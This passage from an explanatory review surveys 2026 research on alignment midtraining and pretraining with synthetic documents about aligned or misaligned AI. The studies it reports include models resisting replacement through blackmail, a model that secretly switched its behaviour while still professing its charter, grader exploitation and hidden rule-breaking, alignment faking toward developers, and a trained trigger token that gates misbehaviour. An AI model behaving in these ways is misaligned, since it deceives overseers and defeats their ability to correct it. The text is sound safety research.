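| Model | Before training | Deliberative alignment, first stage | Midtraining, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

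The advantage was much larger on the older model, and it also depended on how many demonstrations followed. Li and colleagues kept midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, but with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misalignment without it. In that case, midtraining made no lasting difference to the measured result, though a harder test might still have shown a difference between the models.

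Whether the documents explained the values behind their rules also mattered. After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5 sometimes used its own safety rules to justify harm, for example by treating its deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. This happened 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules. The last two specs were equally long, so the difference between them must come from the explanations rather than the added length.

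These agentic tests are weaker evidence about training order than the cheese experiment. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author explained that the team had applied the method to instruction-tuned models because they wanted to know whether it would help finished models. The documents came after the developer's own post-training but before the new demonstrations. Another participant thought this could be risky because a model that already represents itself as an AI system might learn from the documents what its developers want to see, and play along. A base model has no such identity, so it may be more likely to learn the spec as a description of itself. The experiments did not compare using the documents before and after the developer's post-training.

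In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model. They wrote a list of positive traits, then generated conversations in which the assistant shows them and documents about a Gemini that has them. They tested whether the model would validate a user's delusions, break rules under pressure to perform, act harmfully when threatened with replacement, or abandon its traits over a five-turn conversation with an adversarial auditor. Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations.

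The team went many weeks without a positive result from midtraining and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers suspect that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because midtraining a finished assistant can erase its ability to chat and use tools, but they did not test the choice of starting checkpoint separately from their other changes.

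### Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing makes models behave worse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of that material. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems chose the good action in one model's documents and the bad action in the other's.

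Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the current model's own. The researchers based the first set of questions on articles about AI safety and had generated thousands of documents for each question. They based the second set on textbooks and generated no documents for it. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

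| Material about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The model's improvement on the textbook questions shows that it had learned more than the answers to particular questions, although both sets had the same format and general subject.

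All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI chose badly on 9% of the article questions and the ordinary model on 34%. An early version of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data removed some of the effect of post-training. Misalignment rates moved back towards those at the end of midtraining, so in these models the effects of earlier training were harder to remove than those of post-training.

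The documents also had an effect when they were added late in training. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of synthetic documents to the ordinary model, either during midtraining (the last 9% of training) or in a short extra stage that made up the last 1%. Before post-training, later insertion made good documents more beneficial and bad ones more harmful. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. In this comparison, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model with good documents throughout and 15.2% for the one that received them only in the last 1%, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

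Surprisingly, when documents about misaligned AI were present throughout pretraining, the finished model was less misaligned than the ordinary one, whereas documents introduced late increased misalignment, and the increase survived post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the number of documents also differed, and each condition had only one training run, so the result could instead be due to the number of documents or to chance.

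### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of their documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

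On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, especially on the textbook questions. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually had similar scores. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the copy trained on good documents behaved better, and a test of concern for human welfare, where the copy trained on *bad* documents did better. On agentic tests, including tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

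Both kinds of document left the model at least as well aligned as the baseline on every chat test. This suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than whether the AI systems in them behaved well. Documents about misbehaviour may help a model represent alignment failures, which would make those failures easier to correct in later training. Alternatively, they may just make the model better at recognising an alignment test.

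The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch | about the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic tokens | 5.5 billion, or 500 million in the late versions | 340 million |
| Insertion point | throughout, during midtraining, or just after it | between pretraining and post-training |
| Other data in that stage | ordinary text | none |
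| Post-training | conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, with no safety training |
| Tests | questions with two options | the same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of tests. Where the studies used the same questions, the effect went in the same direction. OpenAI's null result comes mostly from tests that were never run by Tice and colleagues, whose models were too weak for agentic tasks. The effect they found might have disappeared on those tests too.

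Post-training is the other strong candidate. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. But the comparison is harder to interpret without safety training, since safety examples might have reinforced or replaced what the documents taught.

The amount and timing of the training data explain less of the difference. Tice and colleagues' late versions worked with 500 million tokens near the end of base-model training, so 340 million tokens after pretraining isn't obviously too few or too late. But a more capable model could need more documents, and it has less room to improve. OpenAI's models started with much higher alignment scores on the shared questions, and they reasoned before answering.

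Training one base model on the documents, then applying both kinds of post-training and both sets of tests, would separate these explanations.

### How much later training it takes to undo the effect

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training more systematically. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter whose rules for sharing out work never mention cost, or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then gave it ordinary instruction tuning and fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

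When the two rules disagreed, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a larger model, with instruction tuning in between.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Replacing 2% was enough to remove most of the starting difference here, whereas in the two-weight model, rare examples that separate the features remove it only slowly.

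The switch to profit did not show in conversation. The switched model's answers still recited the charter's clauses and expressed a preference for following rules about as often as those of the model that had not switched. A developer who checked the midtraining by asking the model about its values would have found no problem.

Developers also hope midtraining will teach behaviour they can't demonstrate. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. With midtraining, GLM followed the other two 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a Gemma model with 27 billion weights followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those clauses without worked examples. In a second setting, an invented version of the Python programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often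 as fine-tuning went on.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. The researchers rewarded a Gemma 4 model only on assignments where both rules gave the same answer. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when measured after supervised fine-tuning on such assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. All the models then leaned towards profit. The rewards favoured neither rule, so something else must have caused this lean, perhaps that comparing prices is easier than applying the charter. When the models reasoned in writing, they sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

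Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an artificial setting. Baines and colleagues also cite a more favourable result from Anthropic, in which training on documents about Claude's constitution improved the model's behaviour on unfamiliar agentic tests, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Companies may also have better methods that they haven't published.

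Unrelated later training can sometimes remove the advantage of training on documents early. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, using either documents or question-and-answer pairs. The document-trained model scored 77% on their test and the other model 40%. After 2,500 ordinary instruction-tuning examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%.

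Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they trained on documents after instruction tuning instead of before it. This is plausible, but the amount of document text could also explain the difference. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used in their late versions. Li and colleagues' method also worked on instruction-tuned models, but they followed the documents with demonstrations that supported the same values, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh's examples had nothing to do with animals.

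### Building a starting point for reinforcement learning

Geodesic Research, several of whose members worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, has responded by adopting a new goal of finding starting points from which a model remains aligned throughout long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. It expects such training to be a major source of misalignment, because the training can reward a model for exploiting its grader or taking unauthorized actions. Once a model has learned these behaviors, later training may not remove them, and an advanced model might protect its aims from correction.

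A good starting point would make the model less likely to try misaligned strategies, make it slower to learn them if training rewarded them, and keep any it did learn from spreading to new situations. Geodesic plans to build such starting points through midtraining and early fine-tuning of large open-weight models, then put them through realistic reinforcement learning. It has moved away from full pretraining runs because midtraining seems to work, lets it use more capable models, and is easier for companies to adopt.

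In the softmax model of reinforcement learning, an initial preference for a good strategy can determine which strategy the policy learns when the alternatives earn the same reward, but it only delays learning a bad strategy that earns more.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a way to limit the damage when training does reward bad behaviour. They adapted inoculation prompting, the technique of openly asking for bad behaviour during training to keep it from spreading. They replaced the request with a new token that had no meaning before midtraining, and used synthetic documents to teach a base model that AI systems may behave badly for research purposes in a "quarantine" mode marked by this token, and behave well everywhere else.

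The main experiment used Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, and had four steps:

1. The researchers midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of its earlier pretraining data.
2. They fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token.
3. They fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. In some versions the advice also had a harmless feature, such as being in German.
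4. They tested it without the token.

The finished model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the harmful data and 17% of questions on other tests. A model with the same later training and system prompts, but without the special documents, had rates of 49% and 41%. The harmless styles still carried over to ordinary use, though to varying degrees. The prompt alone did not help, so the documents must have changed what the model learned from the same harmful examples.

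The subject of the documents explains only part of this. Other versions described a quarantine mode in which the AI relates everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaves no differently. These versions reduced misalignment by an average of 9 points on questions similar to the training data and 13 points on other questions. Teaching a model that its behaviour can depend on a mode may somewhat protect it against misalignment, whatever the mode is for.

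O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that directly rewarded dangerous advice. Without intervention, misalignment rose nearly to its maximum, including on unrelated questions. With documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour, it stayed close to zero outside quarantine mode in every run. Inoculation prompting and every other set of documents failed in at least one run. This is the clearest case here of midtraining still having an effect after reinforcement learning. However, the documents affected only where the bad behaviour appeared. The model still learned it and showed it when the token was present.

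Inoculation prompting worked better when the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions. Misalignment became partly tied to those instructions, and adding similar instructions to a test question made bad answers more likely. Other cues could also bring the behaviour back after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when its prompt contained an ordinary English word instead of the token.

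| System prompt | Questions like the harmful data | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The method's effect also depended on the amount of data and the size of the model. It protected best with 300 million tokens of documents and less well with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model learned more from the many descriptions of bad behaviour than from the condition attached to them. The same recipe did not work reliably on a model with 30 billion weights, and it helped a model with 550 billion only on the less familiar tests. Inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, was at least as good in most comparisons, and O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend their method as a replacement for it.

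### Changing the order without changing the content

Most of these experiments vary what a model learns from as well as when. The two cheese models learned from documents with different explanations, and Tice and colleagues mainly compared models trained with and without extra documents. These designs show that earlier content affects the outcome of identical later training, but they can't show that the same content would have had less effect if it had come later.

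One comparison by Tice and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of timing. Its two late versions trained on the same 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, one during midtraining and the other afterwards. The second also trained on 500 million tokens of repeated midtraining data, so the content was nearly the same. Before post-training, the documents had more influence in the later position. This is consistent with ordinary text gradually weakening what a model learned before it, and it doesn't support the idea that the earliest training has the most influence.

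Evidence on skills is more detailed. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats the data's subject, its share of the mix and its timing as separate variables, and describes midtraining as easing the transition from general text to specialized tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied when during pretraining reinforcement learning can begin. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or both in sequence.

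Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on school-level problems from about 2% to 18%, although some early runs failed. After 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It was less effective on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did, so the pretraining data affected how much the model could learn from later rewards.

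The order of the two methods also affected the variety of solutions a model could find. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@32 of about 81%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. The second model is more reliable on a single attempt, but the first can solve more of the problems if given enough attempts.

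When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) rose and pass@32 (the share solved at least once in 32 attempts) fell slightly. When they applied it directly to the pretrained model, both rose. They suggest that a model already trained on worked solutions mostly refines them, while one that wasn't must find its own. Earlier studies had concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it can already do. In this experiment, that was true only when supervised fine-tuning came first.

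This comparison still changes the training content, because direct reinforcement learning leaves out the worked solutions. The last experiment by Bansal and colleagues keeps them and changes the schedule. Each training step applies the average of two updates, one computed from worked solutions and one from rewards. This gave every copy of the model a higher pass@32 than running the two methods in sequence. It also preserved abilities outside mathematics, where the methods with a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning lost 5 to 8 percentage points. However, its pass@1 was lower than either method achieved alone.

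Researchers could run similar tests for values by repeating Li and colleagues' cheese experiment with the explanations after the preferences, or with the two mixed together. If the models still generalized as before, the explanations would matter regardless of when they came in training.
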